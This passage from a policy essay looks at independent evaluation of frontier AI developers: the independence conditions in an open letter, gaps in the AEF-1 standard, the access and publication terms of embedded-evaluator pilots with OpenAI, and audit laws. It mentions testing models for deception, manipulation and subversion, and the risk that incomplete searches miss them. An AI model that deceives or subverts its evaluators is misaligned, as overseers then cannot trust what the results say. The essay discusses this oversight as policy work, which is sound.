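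In September 2026 the Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which more than 100 people signed. Under its conditions, AI developers may not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and the evaluator may not accept any reward that depends on its findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and be open about their methods, their access and the terms of their work. The letter also asks developers to embed several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree.

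The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it has serious gaps. By his account, its employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer or have a job offer from it. The standard requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns them, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

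Most of these gaps would be easy to close. An evaluator's staff could agree not to take a job with the developer for a year after the assessment, and donors could publish their shareholdings. A strict rule on past employment would exclude many of the few people who know how to test the most advanced models, while hardly anyone would be excluded by a ban on job offers during an assessment.

Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access to influence current evaluations. This complaint is harder to answer, because the developer controls access and no promise by the evaluator can solve the problem. The developer would have to give up some control, for example by guaranteeing access for several years whatever the first report concluded.

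### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

An *embedded* evaluator works inside the developer's offices, with access to systems and people that outsiders don't normally see. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to bring in such evaluators, and Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI. In November, OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

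Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of the arrangement in unusual detail. The six-week pilot, due to begin in early December, concerns OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace but pays neither Transluce nor its staff. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and may screen them for security risks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Security checks are reasonable for people who will handle secret models, but OpenAI could also use its power of approval to keep out a known critic.

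Transluce can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected tests and many records of past runs. OpenAI decides whether it can see more, but Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A reader who knows that OpenAI refused, say, two of ten requests, and what they were for, can judge the findings much better than one who doesn't know that any requests were made. The list can't include anything Transluce didn't know existed, and employees who could have mentioned such things may be cautious since OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers.

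Evaluators' rights to publish seem to have improved. The contract extracts that OpenAI released in 2025 treat an evaluator's results on an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information and require written approval to publish them. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and several evaluators, including METR and Apollo, did publish. In the new pilot, Transluce has editorial control. OpenAI can read the report in advance and request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can say publicly if the redactions significantly affected its conclusions.

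The pilot has one large exception. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found eight faults in an internal model and two in a released one, the public would learn of only two. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, so someone with authority over the company should know about all ten. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee, but the public has to trust the committee to act.

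Apollo has similar protection. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes two further terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so.

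The rule about employees has a sensible purpose, since staff can be mistaken and a rumour could do real damage. But it also gives OpenAI the most control where documents are missing. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, and nobody had written the warning down, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and readers wouldn't know if it was serious.

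Goodfire's arrangement looks less like an outside check. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but a company that a developer may want to buy has an unusual reason to impress that developer. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but counting it as independent confirmation that they are safe would be a mistake.

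Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This protects the public when criminals could exploit the flaw. A fixed period would be safer than an open-ended one, because a developer with no deadline could delay an embarrassing report by working slowly on the repair.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones reports that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed in October. By early December, none of the four had published findings from its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group,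 thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive conclusion. If that happens, Apollo's right to explain its limits will be valuable, because readers could otherwise mistake an incomplete search for a finding of no subversion.

### Voluntary promises and audit laws

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's report can look for another auditor or stop hiring one. CNBC reports that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

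An independent auditor also needs a test that works. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results apply outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex. The heart drug trials had the same weakness, because an auditor with no ties to the drug companies could have counted extra heartbeats perfectly and still approved a drug that killed patients.

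Laws can make audits compulsory and give the government some control over who does them. Fathom, a policy non-profit, has proposed that governments license *independent verification organisations* to test whether AI developers meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 includes such organisations. California has passed two laws, both supported by OpenAI and Anthropic. One creates a framework for these organisations, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. Illinois also has an audit law, with audits starting in 2028.

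A licensed evaluator that passes everybody risks losing its licence. But developers can still choose the most lenient licensed evaluator, which would be industrial selection again. Five honest, licensed evaluators might use different methods and find serious problems in 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of their audits of similar developers. If every developer hired the most lenient one, audits would find serious problems 10 per cent of the time, and the other four evaluators would soon go out of business. If a regulator assigned the five at random instead, the average would be 30 per cent.
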